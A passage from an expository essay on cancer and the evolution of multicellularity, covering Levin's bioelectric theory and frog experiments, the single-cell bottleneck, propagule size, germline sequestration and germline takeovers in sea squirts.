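In Gardner's equation, the effect of selection among a body's cells on later generations depends only on the strength of that selection multiplied by the cells' reproductive value. The transition to animal bodies reduced both factors. A body that grows from one cell contains little genetic variation for selection to act on, and the separation of germline from soma left most cells with no long-term descendants.

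Cancer restores only the first of these factors. Mutation makes the cells differ and selection among them becomes strong, but their reproductive value stays at or near zero. "Reversal" can therefore describe the breakdown of cooperation inside a patient, which happens anew in each patient who develops a tumour, but not a change in the evolution of the species, whose next generation still grows from germline cells.

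## The view that cancer is a loss of shared goals among cells

The biologist Michael Levin starts from what cells build together, whereas the cheating view and the dead-end argument both judge cells by the descendants they leave. A salamander that loses a leg grows a new one of the right size and shape, and the cells then stop multiplying. Levin attributes this coordination to signals between cells. In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (2019), he argues that cancer cells have become isolated from these signals and then behave as their single-celled ancestors did, multiplying as much as possible and moving to wherever conditions are best.

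### What "goal" means in this theory

A goal here is a state to which a system returns after a disturbance, and the term implies no awareness or intention. A thermostat has a goal because the room warms up again after someone opens a window. An experimenter can test whether a tissue has a goal by disturbing it in several ways and observing whether it ends up in the same state each time. A salamander's leg passes this test, since growth ends with a normal leg whether the cut was at the ankle or the thigh.

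Levin uses the term "cognitive light cone" for the size, in space and time, of the largest goal a system can pursue. *Cancermorphic Computing Toward Multilevel Machine Intelligence* (Moreddu and Levin, 2025), a paper mainly about computing designs inspired by cancer, describes it as the scale of the set points that cells can pursue. A single cell keeps its own acidity and energy supply steady. The cells of a regrowing leg work together for weeks or months to restore a structure thousands of times larger than any of them.

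Moreddu and Levin propose that a cancer cell's light cone shrinks to the size of its single-celled ancestor's, so the rest of the body becomes an environment for it to exploit. On this view, the reversal is a shrinking of goals, which could happen in a cell with a normal genome.

The operational definition fits only part of this description. "Multiply as much as possible" is not a state to which a cell returns, so it does not count as a goal. Cancer cells regulate their own acidity and energy supply, but so do healthy cells. An experimenter can, however, observe the loss of the larger goal, because a tumour keeps growing where a healing wound would stop.

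### How signals could join cells together

The proposed mechanism is largely electrical. Cells move ions (charged particles) across their outer membranes, which leaves the inside negative relative to the outside. This difference, called the membrane voltage, is between −10 and −90 millivolts in most resting cells. A cell depolarises when its voltage moves towards zero and hyperpolarises when its voltage becomes more negative.

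Gap junctions are channels that connect the interiors of neighbouring cells. Ions and small molecules pass through them, so a change in one cell can spread across a tissue. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, Levin's 2022 account of the theory, contrasts this with signals such as hormones, which arrive from outside and act on receptors at the cell's surface. If an injured cell produces a pulse of calcium and the pulse spreads through a gap junction, nothing marks the calcium as foreign, so the neighbour responds as if it had been injured itself.

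According to *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, cells joined in this way cooperate because "the size of the self" has grown, not because they have become less selfish. A cell cannot easily harm a neighbour without sharing the effects. In the ten-cell example, by contrast, the mutant gained because other cells bore most of the harm. Moreddu and Levin also suggest that the electrical network stores an organ's normal shape, so a disconnected cell can no longer work towards that shape.

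### Tumour-like behaviour without mutation

Levin's laboratory tested the role of voltage in embryos of the frog *Xenopus laevis*. Normal tadpoles have a small number of round pigment cells, or melanocytes. The researchers used the drug ivermectin to open a chloride channel in other cells, which they named instructor cells, scattered through the embryo. The surrounding water contains less chloride than these cells do, so the negatively charged chloride flows out and the cells depolarise.

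Lobo, Lobikin and Levin (2017), in *Discovering novel phenotypes with automatically inferred dynamic models*, report that in nearly all the tadpoles they treated with ivermectin, melanocytes throughout the body multiplied, grew long branches and invaded organs and blood vessels, although the researchers had used no carcinogen and altered no gene.

In *Selective depolarization of transmembrane potential alters muscle patterning and muscle cell localization*, Lobikin, Paré and colleagues (2015) tested which instructor cells were responsible. They added a more sensitive version of the channel to muscle cells or nerve cells alone, then used a dose of ivermectin too low to affect the natural channels.

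| Cells depolarised | Tadpoles with converted melanocytes | Controls with converted melanocytes |
|---|---|---|
| All instructor cells (Lobo and colleagues) | 97% of 313 | About 1% of 258 |
| Muscle cells only (Lobikin and colleagues) | 83% of 168 | 3% of 111 |
| Nerve cells only (Lobikin and colleagues) | 37% of 164 | 1% of 125 |

Muscle or nerve cells could therefore change melanocytes elsewhere in the body. *Beyond Neurons* reports that depolarising cells in the head was enough to convert melanocytes in the tail. Adding a sodium channel, which depolarises cells using a different ion, also caused conversion, though only in 18 per cent of embryos. This suggests that the voltage matters, not the chloride itself. A drug that blocks the serotonin transporter prevented conversion, so the effect depends on serotonin.

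These experiments show that melanocytes can become invasive without a mutation. The finding may not apply to every cell type, because melanocytes already migrate during normal development and may be easier to convert than cells that stay in one place.

Also, in every experiment before 2017, either all of a tadpole's melanocytes converted or none did. *Collective intelligence* (2024) interprets this as a collective decision by the whole animal. But that interpretation fits poorly with the claim that the cells have become isolated. If each melanocyte acted independently, tadpoles should have had a mixture of normal and converted cells. The melanocytes seem instead to have been responding together to an abnormal signal.

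Lobo and colleagues used a computer model of the signalling network to look for a way to break this pattern. In 576 simulated experiments with up to three drugs or other reagents, only one combination gave an intermediate result. When they tried it on 167 embryos, 22 per cent developed a mixture of normal and converted melanocytes, which no one had seen before. Another 54 per cent converted fully, although the model had predicted only partial conversion or none.

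### Suppressing tumours that oncogenes cause

Chernet and Levin (2013), in *Transmembrane voltage potential is an essential cellular parameter*, found that frog cells with an added oncogene depolarised before a growth was visible. Hyperpolarising the cells made growths less common.

The same researchers then changed the voltage of distant cells. In *Transmembrane voltage potential of somatic cells controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis at long-range*, Chernet and Levin (2014) injected RNA for an oncogene into one cell of a 16-cell embryo and RNA for a hyperpolarising potassium channel into a distant cell. Compared with injecting the oncogene alone, this reduced the share of embryos that developed tumour-like growths by 29 per cent for *Gli1* and 35 per cent for *Xrel3*. Adding chloride to the water, which also hyperpolarises the cells, reduced growths caused by a mutant *KRAS* gene by 37.5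 per cent. Growths often failed to appear even though the cells still made the oncogene's protein.

Chernet, Adams and colleagues (2016), in *Use of genetically encoded, light-gated ion translocators to control tumorigenesis*, used light to control when cells were hyperpolarised. They gave cells with mutant *KRAS* a light-sensitive channel or pump. Hyperpolarising these cells for 24 hours before any growth appeared reduced the number of embryos with growths by 31 or 32 per cent. Light treatment after growths had formed increased by 31 per cent the number of embryos whose growths returned to normal.

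The results are consistent across several oncogenes and several ways of changing voltage, but about two thirds of the expected growths still formed. In these experiments, voltage affected how often an oncogene produced a growth, but the oncogene was still the cause.

### Tumours that stay connected

Chernet, Fields and Levin (2015), in *Long-range gap junctional signaling controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis in Xenopus laevis embryos*, found that blocking gap junctions led to fewer tumours, although it should cause more if cells become cancerous when they lose their links to other cells. They first injected a dye that can pass through gap junctions. It spread from the growths into healthy tissue in all five embryos they tested, which showed that the tumours had not lost their connections.

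Blocking gap junctions reduced tumour incidence by 6.6 per cent on the tumour's side of the embryo and by 15.8 per cent on the opposite side. Extra gap junctions on the opposite side or throughout the embryo increased incidence by 6.4 to 11.4 per cent.

Findings in mammals link cancer to both the loss and the presence of gap junctions. Chernet and colleagues cite mice that lack one gap-junction protein and develop spontaneous liver tumours 25 times as often as normal mice. *Nanotechnology and Cancer Bioelectricity* describes a cancer cell line in which missing gap junctions are associated with greater invasion, but also reports that junctions with astrocytes, a type of supporting brain cell, help cancers spread in the brain. The role of gap junctions may depend on the stage of the disease, because *Cell Systems Bioelectricity* suggests that cells may lose their junctions early in a tumour's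 development and regain them later.

Chernet and colleagues conclude that suppressing tumours may require specific patterns of isolation. This changes the theory, because the important factor would then be which signals a cell receives rather than whether it is connected at all. The revised theory is testable only if it predicts which connections should suppress a tumour. The researchers built a model that does this for the frog embryo, based on voltage differences between the embryo's left and right sides. As they expected, gap junctions had the strongest influence along the left-right axis.

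### Evidence from other laboratories and from mammals

Most of the frog experiments come from Levin's laboratory. In an independent study published in August 2026, *Ivermectin exposition during neurulation induces neural tube defects and neuromuscular alterations*, Catrupay-Valdebenito, Burgos and colleagues in Chile also found that ivermectin changed the pigmentation of *Xenopus* tadpoles. However, they attributed the drug's effects to a different target, the calcium-permeable receptor P2X4. They found similar defects when they blocked P2X4, but not when they blocked the chloride channel that Levin's group had proposed.

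This does not rule out the chloride channel, because Levin's group had argued that *opening* the channel converts melanocytes, and there is no reason to expect blocking it to do the same. A better test would be to block the channel and see whether ivermectin still works. The study confirms an effect on pigmentation but does not establish its mechanism.

In human tissue, cancer is clearly associated with depolarisation. *Bioelectric Dysregulation in Cancer Initiation, Promotion, and Progression* gives a resting voltage of −60 millivolts for normal breast cells and −13 for breast cancer cells from patients. But healthy stem cells and dividing cells have voltages in the same range as cancer cells, according to *The electrical tumor microenvironment* (2026). Cell division may therefore explain much of the difference, just as it may explain why tumours use more of the genome's old genes.

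Experiments that change the voltage can separate cause from effect. *Cancer: A bioelectric disease?* (Desoyer, Šupe and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on glioblastoma, a brain cancer, in which drugs that block sodium channels hyperpolarised stem-like tumour cells. The cells then became more specialised and less able to renew themselves. But only 26 of the 358 records screened met the review's criteria, and some results conflict. Hyperpolarisation can slow cell division but make cells migrate more.

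The same review describes neurons that form synapses with glioblastoma cells. Signals from the neurons depolarise the tumour and speed up its growth, so in this case an electrical connection to healthy tissue makes the cancer worse.

Work on melanoma by Mohita Tagore, Richard White and colleagues supports part of Levin's view. According to the American Association for Cancer Research, normal electrical activity in keratinocytes, the main cells of the outer skin, seems to restrain melanocytes with a mutation in the gene *BRAF*. Some of the mutant cells alter this activity with the neurotransmitter GABA. *Contribution of Keratinocytes in Skin Cancer Initiation and Progression* adds that the signal passes through specialised junctions and some of the affected keratinocytes then promote the tumour. Electrical signalling can evidently restrain cancer, but these cells already had mutations and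 used a new connection to escape this restraint.

### Does the word "goal" add anything?

All of these results can be explained without goals. Chernet and Levin trace the effect of distant cells on tumours to butyrate, a substance that bacteria in the tadpole probably produce. Voltage affects how butyrate moves across cell membranes, and butyrate inhibits enzymes that help control which genes are active. The model that predicted partly converted tadpoles consists of 14 equations for signalling molecules, drugs and the degree of conversion, none of which includes a target shape.

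Levin replies that describing cells in terms of goals is useful in practice. Someone who knows how to set a thermostat can change the temperature without understanding the wiring. *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* proposes that medicine could likewise work through the collective behaviour of cells instead of correcting each faulty molecule. This would justify the language of goals if it led to treatments that a molecular account would miss. The frog experiments do not yet show this, because they changed voltages without identifying a stored target or showing that tumour cells had resumed working towards it.

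### Mutations and the evolution of defences

Most human cancers carry driver mutations, which help a cell multiply or survive. A loss of signalling does not by itself explain why the same genes mutate in so many patients. One reply is that mutations are a common way to disrupt the signals. Some ion channel genes are oncogenes, and the frog experiments show that other oncogenes also depolarise cells.

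*A computational model of organism development and carcinogenesis* goes further and, like the tissue organization field theory, suggests that mutations may be a consequence of cancer and not its cause. The more modest reply is easier to defend, because if mutations were a by-product with no effect on growth, it would be hard to explain why tumours in different patients so often share the same ones.

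A theory of signalling also does not explain why bodies evolved defences against cancer. *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* asks "why is there ever anything but cancer" and answers that signals bind cells to larger goals. That may explain how a body holds together, but not why the signalling network evolved or why mutants have not destroyed it. A mutant that did not respond to the network's signals and kept dividing would still outgrow its neighbours. Selection among organisms can explain why development makes such mutants rare.

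Levin's theory describes a mechanism and the selection-based views describe its evolutionary history, so they are compatible on this point. Moreddu and Levin themselves appeal to selection when they discuss how tumours recruit healthy cells. They consider this ability unlikely to be a specific adaptation because selection does not favour skill in tumours. This reasoning is close to the dead-end argument.

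### Where the predictions differ

The views make different predictions about how a tumour begins. If disrupted signals come first, many cells in a tissue should change at about the same time, before any lineage has outgrown the others. If selection among mutants comes first, the change should begin in one lineage and spread as that lineage grows. The frog melanocytes fit the first pattern, but researchers have not yet found a counterpart in human tumours, and they have rarely observed the earliest stage of those tumours.

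Levin's theory also predicts that mutant cells should behave normally once the right signals are restored, as the mouse tumour cells did when Mintz and Illmensee put them into embryos. If inherited changes in the cells drive the disease, many of the mutant cells should keep multiplying even in healthy surroundings. The frog result falls between these predictions, since hyperpolarisation prevented only about a third of the growths.

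*The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* also points to planarian flatworms and salamanders, which resist cancer despite having many cells that can divide and regenerate tissue. According to the paper, a theory centred on genetic damage would predict more cancer in such animals. A selection-based view can also explain their resistance, because animals with more dividing cells benefit more from strong defences and so are more likely to evolve them. Researchers could test between the two explanations by disrupting electrical signalling in these animals, without raising the mutation rate or weakening their other defences, and seeing whether tumours appear.

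The two views may differ most clearly in what they predict after treatment. If hyperpolarisation slows most of a tumour's cells, selection should favour any mutant that no longer responds to it, and the tumour should eventually grow back. Levin's theory gives no particular reason to expect this resistance. The frog experiments ended while the animals were still tadpoles, too early to show whether resistance would develop.

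## Does starting from a single cell realign the parts?

A mutant cell that keeps dividing despite the body's signals to stop can outgrow its neighbours, yet animals have kept their cells working together for hundreds of millions of years. Many biologists credit the single-cell bottleneck, a life cycle in which every new organism grows from one cell, as a human grows from a fertilised egg. Selfish mutations still arise, but when one is passed on through that single cell, every cell in the new body inherits it, so its carriers have no cooperative cells to exploit.

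### How one cell separates mutants from workers

In the ten-cell example, the mutant outgrew its nine working neighbours. Suppose the group now reproduces by releasing single cells, each of which grows into a new group. A group grown from the mutant contains only mutants. None of them does the shared work, so each leaves one descendant per round, while each cell in a group grown from a worker leaves three.

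If the original group had instead split into two clumps of five, the mutant would have started the next generation with four workers. It would still have had an advantage over them, and its descendants could have kept spreading through successive mixed groups.

Grosberg and Strathmann (2007), in *The Evolution of Multicellularity*, write that the bottleneck returns relatedness among the cells to 1 at the start of each life. It also turns variation that arose inside the parent into variation among its offspring, so selection acts on whole organisms rather than on the cells within them. They argue that a cell in a clonal embryo should grow cilia, the beating hairs that prevent it from dividing, whenever the embryo gains more than the cell loses. They were replying to Buss, who had argued that a cell in an embryo should never grow cilia. His 1987 book largely overlooked the effects of the bottleneck.

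Howe and colleagues describe a human example in the stem cells that produce sperm. These cells divide throughout a man's life, and a few mutations make them divide faster. As he ages, sperm with these mutations become more common than the mutation rate alone would explain. A child who inherits such a mutation carries it in every cell, and the same altered response to growth signals that helped the stem cells multiply causes a developmental disorder.

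The bottleneck gives no protection to the body in which a mutation arises. Every human starts as one cell, and many still develop cancer.

### How propagule size divides the variation

A propagule is the cell or clump of cells that founds a new organism. Suppose that a fraction *p* = 0.1 of a parent's cells are mutants and that each propagule consists of *N* cells drawn from the parent at random. With mutants scored as 1 and other cells as 0, the variance among the parent's cells is *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.09. In the next generation it divides into two parts:

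$$\text{among offspring: } \frac{p(1-p)}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{within offspring: } p(1-p)\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

The table applies these formulas to four propagule sizes. Its last column uses the payoffs from the ten-cell example and assumes that each offspring keeps its founding mixture as it grows.

| Cells per propagule | Variance among offspring | Variance within offspring | Offspring without mutants | Mutant share after one round of division |
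|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0 | 90% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 81% | 8.4% |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 73% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.081 | 35% | 12.3% |

When each offspring starts from a single cell (*N* = 1), all the variation lies among offspring, and the mutant share falls from 10 per cent to 3.6 per cent. When *N* is 10, nine tenths of the variation lies inside offspring, where mutants do better than workers, so the mutant share rises. The share stays the same when *N* is 3, because the fraction of variation among offspring, 1/*N*, then equals the threshold of one third. This fraction is the *R* of the Price equation.

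Larger propagules also separate the two types, but more slowly. With ten cells per propagule, chance alone removes a tenth of the variation within bodies each generation, so about half would remain after seven generations. During that time, mutants can outgrow the workers in every mixed body.

### The cost of starting small

The average offspring does equally well in every row of the table, because a group's success in this example rises in proportion to its share of workers. A gene that makes an organism reproduce through single cells therefore brings no immediate benefit. Michod explains how such a gene can spread anyway, using models in which one gene determines whether cells cooperate and another modifies how the group develops. Copies of the modifier gene that end up in cooperative lineages increase along with those lineages, a process called hitchhiking.

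The modifier also has to overcome the disadvantages of starting from a single cell, which is vulnerable and takes a long time to grow into an adult. Grosberg and Strathmann point out that many organisms devote substantial resources to protecting their offspring while they are small.

In 2001, Denis Roze and Michod modelled this trade-off. Colonies in their model grow, acquire mutations as their cells divide, and then break up into propagules of equal size. Smaller propagules produce smaller adults, which lowers their success. If mutations harm both the cell and the colony, propagule size evolves mainly according to its direct effect on adult size, so selection favours large propagules when size is an advantage. If mutations are selfish, helping the cell but harming the colony, selection can favour small propagules, even single cells, although they produce smaller adults. The difference makes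 sense because selection among cells helps to remove mutations that harm the cell but multiplies selfish ones.

A higher rate of selfish mutation makes small propagules more valuable, but beyond some rate even starting from a single cell is not enough to keep cooperation high. In one run of Michod's model, each division of a cooperating cell has a 0.3 per cent chance of producing a defector, and defectors replicate 10 per cent faster. In a group founded by one cooperator, the share of cooperators falls by about 0.4 during a long development. Cooperation in the population stays close to zero until a further safeguard evolves. In earlier models of organisms without a germline, which Michod described in *Cooperation and conflict in the evolution of individuality*, cooperation can also remain low when every organism starts as a single-celled zygote.

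Grosberg and Strathmann see little evidence that selfish mutants arise often enough in real bodies to make the single-cell bottleneck ineffective. Such a mutant would have to leave its host healthy enough to reproduce, arise in a lineage that produces eggs, sperm or spores, and then build a competitive body out of its own descendants. The last condition is hard to meet even in simple organisms. Without normal strains, most cheating strains of *Myxococcus xanthus*, a bacterium whose cells gather into spore-bearing mounds, form abnormal structures and die out. Building a body with many specialised tissues should be even harder for a selfish mutant.

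A facultative cheat could pass this test, because it exploits cells that lack its mutation but cooperates when all its neighbours carry it. Some wild strains of the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* adjust how many of their cells become spores depending on whether they are alone or mixed with another strain. If this flexibility had no disadvantage, the mutation should spread through the whole population, with or without a bottleneck. But a body grown from one such cell would develop normally, so the mutation would do far less damage than one that made cells cheat unconditionally.

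### Experiments with slime moulds and fungi

When *Dictyostelium* amoebae starve and gather into a fruiting body, about 20 per cent of them die to form the stalk. Researchers can control how closely related the cells in a group are by choosing which cells to mix.

In a study published in 2011, Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues let some lines evolve at low relatedness by mixing the cells between rounds of group formation, and cheating mutants spread. Some of these mutants could no longer build a fruiting body. *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* (2023), a genetic study of the same lines, reports that the loss of fruiting was widespread. Of the small number of non-fruiting clones tested against their ancestors, 75 per cent could cheat them. Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues also examined lines repeatedly restarted from a single cell. They concluded that at such high relatedness,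 mutation and selection within groups are too weak for destructive cheats to spread.

Low relatedness can also change a population for reasons other than cheating. In an earlier experiment, *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness*, Saxer, Brock and colleagues (2010) mixed eight wild strains of the slime mould and kept twelve populations at high relatedness and twelve at low for up to ten rounds of group formation. A single strain prevailed in every high-relatedness population, while three predominated in every low-relatedness one. Cheating did not account for the difference. However, this experiment selected among existing strains, whereas Kuzdzal-Fick's gave new cheats time to evolve.

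The fungus *Neurospora crassa* allows a closer comparison of the two conditions. It grows as a network of threads, and neighbouring networks can fuse and exchange nuclei. Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016), in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, let two variants evolve, one that could fuse with other individuals and one that could not. Cooperation stayed high in the lines that could not fuse but declined in every line that could, and spore yield in those fusing lines fell threefold on average.

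The cause was mutants that invested less in the body of the fungus but competed better for reproduction when they fused with normal individuals. *Somatic deficiency causes reproductive parasitism in a fungus* (2021) likewise found that mutants with defects in the working body parasitized the reproduction of the individuals they fused with.

These experiments strongly support the claim that low relatedness lets cheats spread, but they test the bottleneck only indirectly. In slime moulds and fusing fungi, most of the variation within a group comes from mixing different lineages, whereas in an animal that buds it has to come from new mutations, which accumulate much more slowly. A large propagule could therefore be much less dangerous in an animal than mixing is in a slime mould.

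The finding that obligate multicellularity evolved only where daughter cells stay together after division has a similar limitation. A group that forms by cell division can still reproduce by breaking into large pieces, so the finding shows the importance of clonal growth, not of a single-cell stage in every generation. Organisms whose cells gather instead have had ample time to evolve obligate multicellularity. *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* (Ratcliff, Fankhauser and colleagues, 2015) gives ages of more than 400 million years for the cellular slime moulds and more than 650 million for the myxobacteria, the group that includes *Myxococcus*.

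### Many-celled propagules with one recent ancestor

Snowflake yeast, which grows as clusters of cells, shows that a bottleneck does not require a single-celled propagule. These clusters evolved when researchers selected yeast for settling quickly in a tube, and they appeared in all ten experimental populations within 60 daily transfers. Ratcliff and colleagues found that disabling one gene, *ACE2*, is enough to produce them, because daughter cells then stay attached to their mothers.

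The attached cells form a branching structure. As it grows, the cells press against one another until a link between two of them snaps and a branch breaks off. The branch may contain many cells, but all descend from the cell at its base. Apart from mutations that arose later within the branch, it is as genetically uniform as if it had grown from a single free cell.

In a calculation, Ratcliff and colleagues compared a snowflake of 16 cells, half of them descended from one mutant, with a loose aggregate of the same cells that releases random clumps of up to eight. Every branch that breaks off the snowflake contains either only mutants or only normal cells. Only 0.6 per cent of the aggregate's possible clumps consist entirely of mutants, and for an aggregate of 256 cells the fraction is about 10⁻³⁹. When a mutant is rare, the snowflake usually releases normal branches first. Each loss raises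 the mutant's share of the remaining cells, so a branch made up only of mutants eventually breaks off too.

Offspring clusters therefore closely resemble their parents. The size at which a cluster reproduced had a heritability of 0.84, meaning that genetic differences accounted for 84 per cent of the variation. Selection among clusters can then act efficiently on cluster size and similar traits. However, the yeast has not evolved a defence against cheats, and the separation of mutants is a by-product of how the cells are attached.

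Alexey Kondrashov reached a similar conclusion in a 1994 model, which Grosberg and Strathmann describe. Adding cells to a propagule hardly increases the variation within the offspring if the cells all share a recent common ancestor, but can increase it dramatically if they are distantly related. This could explain why plants, whose rigid cell walls keep close relatives side by side, can reproduce from runners or fragments at little risk. Many animal cells can move, so a mutant lineage can spread through the body and enter a bud from several directions. Grosberg and Strathmann suggest that animals may therefore need single-cell stages more often than plants do.

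### Animals that bud or split

Many animals, however, reproduce for long periods without a single-cell stage. *Hydra*, a small freshwater relative of jellyfish, produces a new bud every few days and reproduces sexually only occasionally. Many sea anemones, starfish, sea cucumbers, flatworms and segmented worms can also bud or split, and Howe and colleagues note that their propagules may contain thousands of cells.

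The most striking case is the planarian flatworm *Schmidtea mediterranea*. Laboratories have maintained asexual strains for decades. These worms reproduce only by tearing themselves in two and regrowing the missing parts, apparently because a chromosomal rearrangement prevents them from making eggs and sperm. As far as anyone can tell, they function as well as sexual strains, so a complex animal body can evidently persist through many generations without a single-cell bottleneck.

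It is less clear how long this can last in nature. Animals that reproduce only by splitting seem to be rare, as one would expect if selfish cell lineages eventually ruin them. But asexual animals may also die out because they adapt poorly to new diseases and changing conditions. Some apparently asexual populations may have sex that nobody has observed, and even an occasional single-cell stage would restore uniformity.

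Most of the other candidates that Grosberg and Strathmann considered in 2007 are open to such doubts. Leafcutter ants and their relatives carry the fungus they farm to each new nest as a pellet of many cells, but genetic data suggest that the fungus sometimes escapes, produces spores and returns to cultivation. Some fungi that live in plant roots have spores with hundreds of nuclei, which should allow differences among the nuclei to build up, but researchers found that the nuclei within a spore were genetically uniform.

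There is little direct evidence of what happens among the cells of animals that reproduce by splitting. Howe and colleagues cite a comparison of planarian populations in which asexual worms had more diverse mitochondrial DNA than sexual ones. This shows that variation accumulates when worms skip the single-cell bottleneck, but not that cells with different variants compete or that the variation harms the worms. To find out, researchers would have to follow cell lineages through many rounds of splitting and see whether any spread at the worm's expense.

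Budding and splitting are so widespread that the earliest animals may have reproduced this way at least sometimes. Those animals probably also had single-cell stages. Choanoflagellates, the closest living relatives of animals, include species that grow small clonal colonies from one cell.

### Other reasons to start from one cell

Even if the bottleneck limits conflict today, it may have evolved for another reason. Sexual reproduction is an obvious candidate, because the fusion of an egg and a sperm requires a single-cell stage. Some asexual animals, such as the Amazon molly fish, also start from one cell, but they descend from sexual ancestors and may have inherited the single-cell stage from them. The bottleneck may also have evolved because a single cell disperses easily and has no room for large parasites that live between cells.

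Lewis Wolpert and Eörs Szathmáry proposed another explanation in 2002. They argued that development depends on cells responding predictably to signals, which works only if all the cells have the same genes and "obey the same rules". A body of genetically different cells would then fail to become complex even if none of them cheated. *Testing the coordination hypothesis* (Jahan, Scott and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with an imaginary human body assembled from diverse cells. A new mutation might end up in the liver in one generation and in part of the brain in the next, so it could spread only if it were useful on average across all these positions.

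Jahan and colleagues tested the idea with ten strains of *Dictyostelium* and 30 lines that had evolved from them without ever forming groups. These lines carried new mutations that had never undergone selection in combination with others, but they had not adapted to compete within groups. The researchers mixed each line with its ancestor in equal parts and found no loss of coordination in four traits related to the groups' movement towards light. The mixtures even produced more spores than expected. However, fewer of their cells both migrated and became spores, as the hypothesis predicts. The lines had been apart for only a few hundred cell divisions, so lineages that had diverged for longer might show stronger incompatibilities.

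In *Fragmentation modes and the evolution of life cycles*, Pichugin, Peña and colleagues (2017) show that single-cell propagules can be advantageous even without mutation, conflict or failures of coordination. Their model contains one type of cell, whose rates of division and death depend on the size of its group. They calculated how fast a population grows for every possible way a group can break into pieces.

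In the simplest example, a lone cell divides at a rate of 1 and a cell in a pair at a rate of 15/8. If cells always separate after dividing, the population grows at a rate of 1. If groups grow to three cells and then break into three single cells, it grows at 1.25. If they instead release one cell and remain a pair, it grows at 1.5. Releasing a single cell gives the fastest growth because it keeps the parent group at its most productive size.

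This result depends on how the benefits of group life increase with group size. In groups of up to 20 cells, releasing one cell tends to be best when the benefits appear only in large groups. Splitting into equal halves is better when cells in small groups already divide much faster than single cells. If group life helps cells survive rather than divide faster, single-cell propagules do well under a wider range of conditions. Dissolving into many single cells can also be best when a group always loses one cell as it breaks up.

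The way a group breaks up also affects how well it can adapt. *Minor variations in multicellular life cycles have major effects on adaptation* (2023) compared simulated filaments that split in two with filaments that dissolve into single cells. New mutant lineages died out by chance more often when filaments split, because splitting produces fewer offspring. Even mutations that improved survival disappeared more often in filaments that split than harmful mutations did in filaments that dissolved.

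In a single-cell stage, one cell must be able to rebuild the whole, a requirement that large propagules don't have to meet. Henriques, van Vliet and Doebeli (2021), in *Multilevel selection favors fragmentation modes that maintain cooperative interactions in multispecies communities*, modelled groups of microbes and measured the highest mutation rate that each way of reproducing could withstand before cheats drove the groups extinct. For groups of one species, single-cell propagules were best. For groups of several species that depend on one another, larger propagules were better, because a single cell carries only one of the species. Single cells were best for these groups only when cells could migrate between groups and replace the missing partners.

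Pichugin and colleagues suggest that their explanation may be simpler than one based on conflict, but the two are compatible. Their model can explain why small groups began to release single cells, while the conflict models explain what happens to mutants afterwards. A life cycle that evolved because it speeds up growth would still separate mutants from workers in every offspring that starts from one cell, but not in the parent group, which in their model can go on growing and releasing cells indefinitely. In animals that reproduce only through eggs and sperm, the parent eventually dies, so every cell lineage that continues must pass through the single-cell stage.

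## Does setting aside the germline early prevent conflict?

A cell lineage can pass through the single-cell stage only if some of its cells become eggs or sperm. In many animals, the cells that can do so (the germline) separate from the rest of the body (the soma) while the embryo is still small, and no somatic cell can join them later. Biologists call this early germline sequestration. A selfish mutation that arises in the soma after this separation cannot reach the animal's offspring.

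### How closing the germline shuts out mutants

The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* separates its germline after only four rounds of cell division. Molecules the mother placed on one side of the egg end up in a single cell lineage and mark it as the germline. If researchers remove the germline precursors from the embryo, the worm develops normally but has no eggs or sperm, because no other cells can replace those precursors. Howe and colleagues describe the same result in 16-cell sea urchin embryos. The germline separates about six and a half days after fertilisation in mice and after several weeks in humans, still long before either can reproduce.

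Until the germline closes, a mutant can still reach the next generation. In an invented example, one in a million new cells acquires a certain mutation. If the mutation is neutral, mutants divide as fast as other cells. If it is selfish, they leave three descendants for every two that a normal cell leaves. With *u* as the mutation rate, the expected ratio of selfish mutants to normal cells after *k* rounds of division is

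$$u\,\frac{1.5^k-1}{0.5}$$

For a neutral mutation, the ratio is simply *ku*. The table gives the expected number of mutants per million cells when the germline closes.

| Rounds of division before closure | Neutral mutation | Selfish mutation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 113 |
| 20 | 20 | About 6,600 |

Setting aside the germline early works best against selfish mutations, which spread by making their cells outgrow others. If the germline is a random sample of the cells present when it is set aside, doing this after 4 rounds of cell division instead of 20 reduces inherited neutral mutations fivefold and inherited selfish mutations about 800-fold.

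Setting aside the germline early does not stop selection inside it. The cells that produce a man's sperm have divided about 400 times by the time he is 30, and some mutations spread because they make the cells carrying them divide faster. Not all animals permanently separate their germline from the rest of the body. Sponges, *Hydra* and planarian flatworms have stem cells that can produce both somatic and reproductive cells throughout life, and some starfish can regrow their gonads.

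### Germline parasites in sea squirts

Cells that reach another animal's germline can be very successful cheats. The colonial sea squirt *Botryllus schlosseri* consists of many small, genetically identical bodies that share blood vessels, and it grows a new generation of bodies every week. *Increased collective migration correlates with germline stem cell competition* (Fentress and De Tomaso, 2023) reports that the embryo sets its germ cells aside early, but some remain mobile stem cells for life. Each week they migrate to the new bodies, where some become eggs or sperm.

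When two colonies grow into contact, their blood vessels fuse if the colonies share at least one variant of a recognition gene. Germline stem cells can then cross from one colony to the other. In some pairs, one colony's cells take over completely, and both colonies produce only that colony's eggs and sperm. The losing colony still builds and feeds its own bodies, but they pass on only the other colony's genes. The takeover can last for years, even if researchers cut the colonies apart. In earlier experiments described in *Stem Cells and Innate Immunity in Aquatic Invertebrates*, colonies that had been fused for a few days produced the other colony's offspring through 15 generations of new bodies.

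Fentress and De Tomaso found complete takeovers in 15 per cent of the compatible pairs they tested. The same colonies won whenever the researchers repeated a pairing, and the ability to win is heritable. Stem cells from winning colonies also migrated faster and in larger clusters than those from losing colonies.

Unlike an ordinary tumour, a sea squirt cell lineage that takes over another colony's germline leaves offspring, so selection can make it a better competitor over many generations. Setting aside the germline early keeps out the body's own somatic cells but doesn't keep out germ cells from another colony, so it does not prevent these takeovers. The recognition gene offers some protection by limiting fusion mainly to relatives.

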